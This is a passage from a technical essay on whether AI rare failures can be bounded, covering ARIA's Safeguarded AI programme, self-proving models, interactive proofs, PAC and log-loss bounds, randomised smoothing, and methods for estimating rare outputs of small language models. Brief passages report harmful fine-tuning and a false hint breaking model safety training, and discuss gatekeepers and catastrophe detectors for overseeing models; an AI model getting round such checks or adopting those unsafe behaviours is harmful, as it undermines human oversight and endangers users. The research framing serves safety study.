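The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which Dalrymple led at first. It has changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a planned team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and proof.

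It then dropped the next phase of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the earlier plan was based on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which turned out to be wrong. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who now directs the programme, also considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to let powerful AI act only through a verified gatekeeper. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

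These changes partly answer Dickson's doubt that AI would help much with verification before it was too late, but they do little to answer his doubts about modelling the world. In 2025 Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls traffic between computers. A firewall's inputs, outputs and rules are all digital, so it needs only a very simple world model. A success would be valuable for power grids and air traffic control, but it would not test the most disputed part of the original proposal. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI that writes verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for making general-purpose AI safe.

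Where a neural network controls a physical system, Ammann's thesis concedes that a direct proof may be impractical, and proposes learned certificates instead. One type is a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the system and meets three conditions:

- It is zero or below in every starting state.
- It is above zero in every unsafe state.
- No action of the controller takes the system from zero or below to above zero.

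A system that meets all three conditions can never reach an unsafe state. A neural network can search for such a function by trial and error, and a small trusted program then checks the result. If the controller is itself a neural network, the third condition covers its output in infinitely many states, so the program needs bounds like those in the two-neuron example.

### A proof with every answer

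A less demanding option is to have the model prove each answer as it gives it, without proving anything about the model itself. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues call such a model self-proving in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), which appeared at NeurIPS the following year as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

The model P receives a question x, gives an answer y, and then tries to convince a verifier V, a fairly simple program that people have written and analysed. V may ask several rounds of questions before it accepts or rejects. Two different guarantees apply:

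- Soundness: for every question x, every wrong answer y and every possible prover, V accepts with probability at most s.
- Verifiability: if x comes from the input distribution, the model gives an answer and convinces V with probability at least β.

Soundness is a worst-case guarantee that the verifier V will almost never accept a wrong answer, even from a malign model with unlimited computing power and a complete description of V. Verifiability measures how often a self-proving model proves its answers to V, averaged over inputs, and it depends on how well training went. The model may therefore fail to prove its answer to an unusual question, but the soundness guarantee still holds.

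Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. Suppose the model answers that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Its proof is the pair 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 18, so none can be larger than 18. No valid pair exists for a wrong answer, so s is zero.

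They trained a small language model on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, in several ways:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Even with the best method, the verifier would have to reject 4% of the answers to provide the guarantee, and about two-thirds of the rejected answers would be correct. This matters little where a user can ask again or do without an answer, but an autopilot has to keep steering, so it would need a safe backup for when its output is rejected.

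### Why the answers must be checkable

For many tasks, a verifier can reduce the chance of error to any desired level, though not to zero. Suppose a model is asked to multiply two large tables of numbers, A and B, and outputs C. The verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes far less computation than multiplying the tables. A wrong C passes each check with probability at most one half, so it passes thirty independent checks with probability less than one in a billion.

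This probability comes from the verifier's own random choices, not from an input distribution, so it is the same for a question nobody has asked before, and an attacker cannot raise it by choosing the question. With 60 checks, an attacker who tried a billion times would still have less than a one in a billion chance of succeeding even once.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes applying this kind of guarantee to AI safety through doubly-efficient interactive proofs. In these proofs, an honest prover needs only a feasible amount of computation, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. The error can be as low as 2^−σ for any whole number σ, even if a dishonest prover has unlimited computing power.

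All this depends on tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. If checking took as much work as solving, the verifier could solve the problem itself and would not need the model. Proving that the verifier is sound also requires a precise definition of a right answer. Such a definition exists for arithmetic and for whether a program meets a formal specification, but not for whether a medical recommendation will harm a particular patient. Amit and colleagues' methods also require a separately trained model for each task.

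Replacing the verifier with a person or a language model widens the range of tasks but gives up the proof of soundness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that its authors' earlier guarantees for human verifiers assumed an idealised human. *Trust but Verify* (2026) used a language model as the verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, the answers it accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected, because it lacked the subject knowledge to spot the mistakes. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) also trains verifiers instead of writing them by hand, and describes another method that gets stronger guarantees by examining the model's internals but does not yet work at the same scale.

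Even a perfect proof checker can verify a proof of the wrong statement. In the system that *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes, one language model translates a mathematical problem into Lean, another writes a proof, and Lean checks it. A third language model has to judge whether the translation means the same as the original. If it accepts a wrong translation, the proof can be valid without solving the original problem.

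Interactive proofs could in principle make it practical to apply the Alignment Research Center's catastrophe detector to every output. If such proofs can handle the detector's computation, a model could run the detector on its own answer and prove to a verifier that uses little compute that the result was 0. Operators could then block every answer without a valid proof, although someone would still have to invent the detector.

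## Whether a small average error can bound a rare failure

A small expected loss does limit how often a model can fail badly. The limit comes from Markov's inequality, which holds for any loss that is never negative:

P(loss ≥ t) ≤ E[loss] / t

If the loss reaches t on a fraction p of inputs, those inputs alone add at least p × t to the average, so p cannot exceed the average divided by t.

The difficulty is that the bound can be very loose. Suppose again that an assistant gives poor answers to 5% of requests and a catastrophic answer to one in a billion, and that either kind of answer has a loss of 1. Its expected loss is about 0.05, so Markov's inequality only limits catastrophes to 5% of requests, which is 50 million times the true rate. With t = 1, a bound of 10⁻⁹ requires an expected loss of at most 10⁻⁹, and someone has to know the average that precisely. An assistant with ordinary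 flaws would fail this standard even if it never gave a catastrophic answer.

Developers can tighten the bound by counting catastrophes more heavily. If each one is assigned a loss of a billion, the expected loss is 1.05 and the inequality gives a bound of 1.05 × 10⁻⁹, almost exactly the true probability. But the heavier weight also makes the average harder to measure, because a test of practical size would still almost certainly miss the catastrophes and put the average at 0.05.

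### Two models with the same averages

Suppose models A and B give identical answers except on a set of inputs with total probability 10⁻⁹, where A refuses and B does something catastrophic. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, their expected losses differ by at most 10⁻⁹. A theory that predicts expected loss to within 10⁻⁶ would be very accurate by current standards, but its prediction would fit both models equally well.

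Predicting more averages would not help. If a score lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the input and the answer, as scores for accuracy, toxicity and refusal do, its average also differs by at most 10⁻⁹ between A and B.

A theorist could still judge whether a network is more likely to be A or B by using something other than the average loss. A and B have different weights, and their internal activations may differ even on ordinary inputs, which is why the Alignment Research Center looks inside the network. Training may also be much more likely to produce A than B. Singular learning theory's trade-off between loss and complexity is an attempt to calculate such differences in likelihood.

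### How many examples a guarantee needs

A standard guarantee about error rates in learning theory is the probably approximately correct (PAC) bound. Under this bound, the trained model's error rate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ over the random choice of training examples.

The simplest case shows what this costs. Suppose training picks one of H possible models and the chosen model makes no errors on n examples. A model with an error rate above ε gets through all n with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any such model gets through is therefore at most H e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

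n = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a single model chosen in advance, ln H is zero, and 95% confidence requires about 3/ε examples, as in the rule of three. For a network with a billion weights of 16 bits each, ln H is about 11 billion. Bounding its error rate at one in a billion would require about 10¹⁹ examples, roughly five million times the 2 trillion tokens in the largest training run in the scaling-law table. If "error" means a catastrophic answer, the catastrophe detector would have to check the model's answer to every example.

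Counting every possible setting of the weights is crude, and sharper measures of complexity can greatly reduce the ln H term. They cannot remove the division by ε, because a learner with far fewer than 1/ε examples will probably never see an input on which Models A and B differ. If no available model is perfect, the number of examples needed to get within ε of the best one can grow as fast as 1/ε².

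### A bound from log loss

The loss used to train language models seems more promising, because it penalises a model for giving probability to text that never occurs. Suppose a behaviour never occurs in the distribution of training text, but the model produces it with probability q per sequence. We could edit the model by setting the probability of every sequence that shows the behaviour to zero and dividing the other probabilities by 1 − q. Every sequence that does occur would become more probable, and the loss on each would fall by −log(1 − q) nats.

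No model can have an average loss below the entropy of the data, which is the loss of a model that knows the true distribution. If the original model's loss is K nats per sequence above the entropy, the edit cannot lower it by more than K. Therefore

−log(1 − q) ≤ K, which means q ≤ 1 − e^(−K)

For small K, the bound is almost equal to K. Unlike the PAC bound, it doesn't depend on the number of weights or the method of training.

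To get q below one in a billion, K has to be about 10⁻⁹ nats per sequence. For sequences of 1,000 tokens, that is 10⁻¹² nats per token. The best forecasts of language-model loss have an error of about 0.003 nats per token, three billion times too large. Over 1,000 tokens, that error adds up to 3 nats, and with a K of 3, q could be as high as 95%.

The loss of real models is also much too far above the entropy of human text for the bound to be useful, even if the loss could be forecast exactly. According to the fitted Chinchilla law, a model with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens has a loss 0.137 nats per token above the floor. Over 1,000 tokens, this adds up to 137 nats, which makes the bound indistinguishable from 100%. The floor is also only an estimate from a fitted curve, and nobody knows the true entropy to anywhere near twelve decimal places.

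Two further conditions weaken the bound:

- The behaviour may occur in the data. If one training sequence in a billion shows it, a K of 10⁻⁹ allows the model to show it about 3.1 times in a billion. Text from the web contains many examples of harmful behaviour, and a model that imitated the web perfectly would reproduce them at the same rate.
- The bound covers whole sequences that the model generates from nothing. If a particular prompt begins only one training sequence in a million, the excess loss on replies to that prompt can be a million times K.

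The bound compares a model with the text it learned to imitate. Fine-tuning removes the basis for this comparison because it trains the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and earn rewards, rather than to imitate that text. In reward training, there may not even be a distribution of correct answers from which to measure an excess loss. If the fine-tuning data are example answers, K can be defined again, but it has to be measured for the new model on the new distribution.

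Small changes in training can also make uncommon behaviour much more common. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments on two chat models. One pass through Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. Five passes through ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

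Chen and colleagues' own experiments show a similar contrast between average and extreme changes to a model's weights. They took three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and moved the weights in random directions. Up to a certain distance, scores for language, mathematics, coding and safety hardly changed in nearly every direction. They then used optimisation to find the most damaging direction, which an average over random directions would not have revealed, and a short move along it destroyed all four abilities.

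### Why infinite-width limits fail in the tail

Much of the theory of typical behaviour starts from infinitely wide networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes the "Discretization Hypothesis", a belief shared by many theorists that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Similarly, a weather model approximates a continuous atmosphere with a grid, and its error shrinks as the grid gets finer. Nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it. Even if it is true, an approximation with a very small average error can still be inaccurate for rare events.

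One example is a random network with one hidden layer of n ReLU units and normally distributed weights, scaled so that its output for one fixed input has mean 0 and variance 1. As n grows, the distribution of the output over random weights approaches a normal distribution. The table compares the probability of an output above 6 for different values of n. In the limit, this probability is about one in a billion.

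| Width n | Probability of an output above 6 | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 |
| Infinite | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |

For a given draw of the hidden layer's weights, the output is exactly normal, but its variance depends on the draw. Most outputs above 6 come from the few draws with an unusually large variance, and such draws disappear in the infinite-width limit. At width 100, the probability of an output above 6 is only 0.00000005 higher than in the limit, but it is 50 times as large.

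The normal approximation can also overestimate the probability of a rare event. The sum of 30 fair coin flips, each scored as +1 or −1, can never be more than about 5.5 standard deviations from its mean, but the approximation gives a probability of about one in a billion that the sum exceeds its mean by at least 6 standard deviations.

In these examples we can calculate the true probability and check the limit against it. For more complicated networks, theorists rely on theorems that bound the error, typically by a constant times a power of the width n, such as 1/n or 1/√n. If a theorem guarantees that the limit gives every probability to within 1/n, then at width 1,000 the true probability of an output above 6 could be anything from zero to about 0.001, a million times the probability in the limit. The width would have to be about a billion for the guaranteed error to be as small as the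 probability in the limit, or about 10¹⁸ if the guaranteed error were 1/√n.

### Exponential moments and large deviations

A different average can give a much better bound. For any positive number λ, applying Markov's inequality to e^(λX) instead of X gives

P(X ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λt) E[e^(λX)]

The expected value on the right is called an exponential moment. For a standard normal variable it equals e^(λ²/2), and the bound is smallest at λ = t, where it equals e^(−t²/2). At t = 6 the bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, about 15 times the true probability. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives 1/36.

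So the right average can bound an event with a probability of one in a billion. But sampling cannot measure that average, because with λ = 6, nearly all of E[e^(6X)] comes from values of X around 6, which are about as rare as the event itself. A theory would have to derive the exponential moment from the structure of the system.

Large deviation theory does this for systems with many random parts. It describes probabilities that shrink exponentially as the system grows:

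P(Xₙ in B) ≈ e^(−n I)

Here n is the size of the system, B is a set of unusual outcomes, and I measures how unlikely the most likely outcome in B is. For an average of independent quantities, Cramér's theorem gives I in terms of their exponential moments.

Mathematicians have recently proved large-deviation results for wide networks. *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU activation* (2024) covers deep networks on a finite set of inputs. *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* (Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues, 2026) extends this to every input in a bounded, closed region at once and repairs a gap in the earlier proof. Its theorem, which holds for ReLU and other activation functions of limited slope, can therefore describe how likely a random network is to produce an extreme output on any input in the region, including the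 worst one.

This is a worst-case statement over inputs, but the probability is over random starting weights. Macci and colleagues prove nothing about trained networks. They describe large deviations during training as "a largely open problem", with some results for networks with one hidden layer.

The theorem also concerns rarer events than safety work usually needs to consider. It divides the output by √n, so at width 1,000 it describes outputs around 32 times the usual size. A normal distribution would give outputs that large a probability of roughly e^(−500). The theorem determines only the main term in the exponent and does not give the size of the error at a particular width. If the exponent were wrong by 1% of n at width 1,000, the probability would be wrong by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

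*Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli, 2026) proves the result closest to a trained network. It is a large deviation result for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in a picture. The result covers the distribution of these networks after Bayesian learning from a fixed number of examples, as the number of channels (the equivalent of width) goes to infinity.

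In this limit, the network fits the examples without changing its internal representations much, and it learns no new features. Theorists call this lazy training. Networks do learn features in a different version of the limit, but these large deviation results do not cover it. Much of a language model's ability comes from learned features, and a tendency to deceive would presumably depend on them too.

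Large deviation theory is the right kind of mathematics for bounding rare failures, but so far theorists have applied it to random weights, not to random inputs to one trained network.

One result does address random inputs to a fixed function. Suppose the function's output never changes by more than L per unit of distance between inputs, and each coordinate of the input is independently and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The probability that the output exceeds its average by t or more is then at most e^(−t²/(2L²σ²)). This bound reaches one in a billion when t is about 6.4Lσ. The average bounds a rare event here because L is a worst-case limit on the slope. For large networks, the provable values of L are usually far too high to be useful, and real requests are not normally distributed.

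### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by adding the noise deliberately. To classify a picture x, the system adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks the network for a label, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It then returns the most common label. If a label has probability p under the noise, and p is above one half, the system will return the same label for every picture within a distance of

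σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. An average over noise has produced a worst-case claim about infinitely many pictures.

The proof considers the least favourable network that still gives the label with probability p around x. Its errors all lie on one side of a flat boundary, beyond which every noisy picture gets a different label. Moving x a distance r straight towards the boundary reduces the label's probability to

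Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

and no other network can lose more. This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p). An attacker may choose the new picture, but not the noise that the system adds afterwards. The noise around nearby pictures overlaps so much that an attacker cannot make failures common around one without making them noticeable around the other.

The system has to estimate p by sampling, but a modest sample is enough. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37. Reducing the chance of a false certificate from 5% to one in a billion lowers the bound on p to 0.979 and the radius to 1.02. An attacker who cannot predict the noise cannot raise the chance of a false certificate by choosing the input, as with the random checks of a multiplication.

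A radius of 1.16 is small for a picture. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to this radius could change all of them by about 0.02, or one of them by any amount. Larger radii are difficult to reach because Φ⁻¹(p) grows very slowly. Even p = 1 − 10⁻⁹ gives a radius of only 3.0 with the same noise. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but also makes the picture harder to recognise.

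The certified label may still be wrong. The certificate applies to the smoothed system, which must run the network many times per picture, not to the network alone. It also covers only inputs close to the one tested. A system could certify each request as it arrived, but rewording a harmful request can greatly change the numbers that represent it without changing its meaning. To certify an agent that writes long replies and uses tools, someone would first have to reduce its behaviour to a score or a choice between a few labels.

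Chen and colleagues apply the same inequality to noise in a model's weights, to bound the damage that any fine-tuning could do. They find that Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, keeps its safety score under noise with σ = 0.003. If the noisy model scores 90%, the inequality guarantees a score of at least 50% after any change to the weights with a total length below 0.0038. The guarantee covers only tiny changes, since the noise typically has a length of about 250, roughly 65,000 times that limit. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose, and show that training can increase the tolerated noise about fivefold.

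The guarantee in this version also concerns the average benchmark score. A model could satisfy it and still fail on every input of a rare kind, just as model B could match model A's averages.

### Whether mistakes can be predicted at all

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that useful worst-case bounds may be impossible to compute. Their argument uses online learning, in which a learner answers a series of yes-or-no questions and hears the correct answer after each one. Littlestone's dimension is the lowest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee, whatever the questions. If one of eight known rules determines the correct answers, a learner can always follow the majority of the rules that still fit. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most three.

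Spelda and Stritecky treat a language model's answer to a forbidden request as a problem of this kind. At each step the model classifies a candidate token as part of the safest response or not, and the possible rules are the safe responses it has learned. They argue that if nobody can efficiently approximate the Littlestone dimension of this set, nobody can predict how many mistakes the model will make. They think this could help safety, because attackers couldn't predictably break the model's training.

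They base the claim on Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*. That proof does assume a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in which even algorithms that use randomness need exponential time to solve 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Its algorithm is deterministic, so it refutes the randomised version too.

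The proof that Spelda and Stritecky cite therefore no longer supports their claim, but the claim could still be true. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the consequences of a false hypothesis need not be false. OpenAI's algorithm also has no practical effect for now. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

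Another proof was already available in *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022), which shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the dimension to within any constant factor if the planted clique hypothesis is true. Under that hypothesis, no efficient algorithm can tell a random network from one in which someone has hidden a large group of points that are all connected to each other. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect this proof. Spelda and Stritecky could use the result for their claim about prediction, but they would have to rework their claim about attackers, which relies on details of the 2017 construction.

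The argument has weaknesses that no hardness proof can fix. Littlestone's dimension is the lowest worst-case number of mistakes that any learner can guarantee, so a particular model's worst case may be much higher, and knowing the dimension would not limit that model's mistakes. A rough limit for the best learner is also easy to find, since the halving argument shows that a million possible responses imply at most 19 mistakes. Manurangsi's result is that no efficient algorithm can do much better than such rough limits on every set of responses, but a developer's actual set may be an easy one.

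Each of these mistakes is also a token that differs from one preferred response, so a harmless paraphrase might contain dozens of them and a dangerous answer only one. Even a perfect prediction of the number of mistakes would therefore not give the probability of a catastrophe.

Spelda and Stritecky's evidence consists of six prompts to four models, all about Littlestone's dimension itself. Four of the prompts included the 2017 paper, and the models began their answers to these with the preferred sentence, as predicted. In another prompt, a false hint was enough to make GPT-4o give an answer that Spelda and Stritecky count as unsafe. An attacker could write such a hint without knowing the model's mistake bound.

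## Whether estimates from internal structure beat sampling on rare events

A network's weights and activations might reveal a rare failure that average scores miss. Researchers have compared several algorithms that use this information to sampling, on small language models and random networks.

A fair comparison must account for computation. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* gives the example of a model that chooses between ten numbers. Someone could estimate its accuracy at 10% without analysing it, which would count as a very crude mechanistic estimate. The centre therefore usually compares an estimate's squared error with that of sampling using the same amount of computation. For rare events, a useful estimate must also be more accurate than a guess of zero.

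### One rare token in a small language model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four methods on three transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by today's standards. The models always output the highest-scoring token, so only the input was random. Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently from one of eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish text or Python code.

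For each model and source of inputs, Wu and Hilton ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and selected up to 256 target tokens that it output with probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then tested how well each method estimated these probabilities using about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would almost always count zero occurrences of a target token.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, applied here to inputs instead of replies. If p(x) is the probability of an input under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under a new one, then for a target token t

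P[M(x) = t] = E[(p(x)/q(x)) × 1(M(x) = t)], with x drawn from q

where 1(M(x) = t) is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. Suppose one random input in ten million triggers the target, and the new distribution makes every triggering input 100,000 times as likely. About one input in 100 now triggers it, each with a weight of 1/100,000, so the average is still one in ten million. But 65,000 runs will contain about 650 triggers instead of probably none.

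The simpler version identifies which tokens at each position tend to raise the target's score and samples those more often. The other version moves from one input to the next by replacing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

Quadratic logit decomposition models the activations instead of searching for triggers. It takes the model's last internal activations, from which a single matrix multiplication gives the score of every token, and proceeds in three steps:

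- It records the activations for n random inputs.
- It finds the smallest change from the average activation that would produce the target token, relative to how much the activations normally vary. It then splits each recorded activation into a part a in that direction and a remainder b.
- It combines every a with every b. The estimate is the share of these n² artificial activations that produce the target.

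With n = 65,536, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and a program can count the successful ones without listing them all. The combinations are realistic only if a and b are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated. The gain also depends on both a and b affecting the target. Roughly 10,000 samples are enough to detect a target with probability 10⁻⁸ if it depends equally on a and b, but if it depends on a alone, the method needs about 100 million, as many as plain sampling.

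The table shows the typical factor by which each method was wrong, calculated from Wu and Hilton's squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The best constant guess represents plain sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the target's score gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
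| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition at every model size. The random walk did best on the four-layer model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. When Wu and Hilton gave quadratic logit decomposition many more samples, it improved but levelled off while still worse than importance sampling, so its main problem is the assumption of independence rather than a shortage of samples.

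This result counts against modelling activations, and Wu and Hilton call their method only an early proof of concept. They still want more research on modelling activations, because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, as red teams already do. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate would amount to ordinary adversarial training.

Estimating the probability of an output can also be easy when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. The experiment did not include such cases, since every target token had appeared at least a few times in the 4.3 billion random runs.

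Quadratic logit decomposition also doesn't count as mechanistic under the centre's later rule, because it extrapolates from sampled activations. Its worse performance is therefore weak evidence about how well estimates deduced from the weights would perform.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested another activation method on the same models, sources and range of probabilities. Let s be the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so that the model outputs the target when s is above 0. For a series of rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to 0,

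P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ the level before it)

The program starts with 2,000 activations and sets the first level so that 40% of them reach it. It discards the rest and copies the survivors until it has 2,000 again. It then moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that would take one below the level, and repeats with a higher level. Each step only has to measure a probability of 40% or more, and the estimate is the product of these probabilities. A probability of 10⁻⁵ takes 13 steps (0.4¹² × 0.6 ≈ 10⁻⁵), and one of 10⁻⁹ takes 23 (0.4²² × 0.57 ≈ 10⁻⁹).

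Eshra and colleagues apply the same principle to prompts. Their program varies activations, which are easier to change gradually than text, but after the first few moves the activations no longer come from real inputs. The program draws them from a distribution fitted to about 65,000 real activations, so it estimates the target's probability under that distribution and may count activations that no text could produce.

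The choice of fitted distribution can greatly affect the estimates. Parulekar and Liu checked 12 target tokens for hexadecimal strings in the two-layer model. Their standard choice, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, gave one estimate that was at least 1,000 times too low. A normal distribution gave 11 such estimates, and a distribution with heavier tails than the standard choice gave none. For two other sources, the choice made little difference.

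### Why the ranking of methods reverses

Which activation method comes out ahead depends on how the evaluator scores errors. Wu and Hilton's main measure was the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate q is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates, and it is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's alternative remains finite at zero without this adjustment, and its parameter α sets how heavily it penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalises both about equally, and at α = 2 it is close to the Itakura–Saito loss. The table leaves out the small correction that keeps the loss finite.

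| Estimate | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

With α = 1.5, the splitting method had a lower average loss than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer model (17 against 67), the two-layer model (51 against 54) and the four-layer model (28 against 47). With α = 2, its loss was higher on all three (about 670 against 8, 20,500 against 2,000 and 4,500 against 860). Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting method's estimates are centred closer to the truth but vary more, and its severe underestimates dominate its average loss when α is 2.

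Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, so a developer could reasonably prefer the method that usually overestimates. But its estimates are not upper bounds. With α = 2, an overestimate adds very little to the loss, so an average loss of 2,000 on the two-layer model must come from underestimates, some of them severe.

Importance sampling did far worse than both activation methods in this comparison, reversing the 2024 result. For the rarest tokens, it often found no triggering input and estimated zero, an error that the 2024 adjustment had penalized less. The size of the gap means little because it depends on the penalty for zero estimates, which the evaluator chooses. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the 2024 code, which improved quadratic logit decomposition.

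The splitting method's lead with α = 1.5 is also uncertain. For a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the "true" value is estimated from only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs, so its standard error is 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded tokens with fewer than 20 occurrences, the splitting method no longer consistently beat quadratic logit decomposition. It also took 300 to 400 times as long per token as quadratic logit decomposition, and 3 to 7 times as long as importance sampling.

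Both studies cover only single tokens and artificial strings. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one particular token could filter it out. Harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens, and the tokens in real requests are not independent.

### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues use no samples, but they study a much simpler setting, untrained multilayer perceptrons with normally distributed inputs. Their method, cumulant propagation, extends the covariance calculation described earlier. The first cumulant of a distribution is its mean and the second is its variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. For a normal distribution, every cumulant from the third onwards is zero.

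In a wide random network, each unit's input is nearly normal, so the algorithm can ignore all but the first few cumulants:

- It chooses the highest order K to track, and starts with the cumulants of the input distribution.
- At each weight matrix, it calculates how the matrix changes the cumulants it tracks. This step adds no new error.
- At each non-linear function, it replaces the function with a series of polynomials and uses the first terms to calculate the new cumulants.
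- At the output, it reports the first cumulant, which is the estimated average.

Two different units in a wide layer are only weakly correlated, so later terms in the series shrink quickly. This fails when the same unit appears more than once, because a unit is perfectly correlated with itself. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated units separately, and also track one extra number when K is odd. With both refinements, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. Without them, the error did not fall as width increased.

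Running a network of width n once takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling needs about n²/ε² for a typical error of ε. The best version of cumulant propagation needs n/ε², because it stores the higher cumulants in a compressed form. At width 256 with ε = 0.001, cumulant propagation takes about 260 million operations and sampling takes 66 billion, ignoring constant factors, which can be large. The proof covers a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and values of ε no larger than about 1/n.

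In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 or slightly more with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked four orders of cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the method often does worse than sampling because the programs have not been seriously optimised, according to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

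To study rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last non-linear function with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input is above 3. They tested 205 random networks with four hidden layers and width 256, tracking cumulants up to the third order. Each estimate used about as much computation as 5,695 samples.

When an event's probability is about 1.8 in a million, 100 times below 1/N for N samples, sampling has a typical error ten times the probability itself. Guessing zero gives a relative error of 100%, while cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%.

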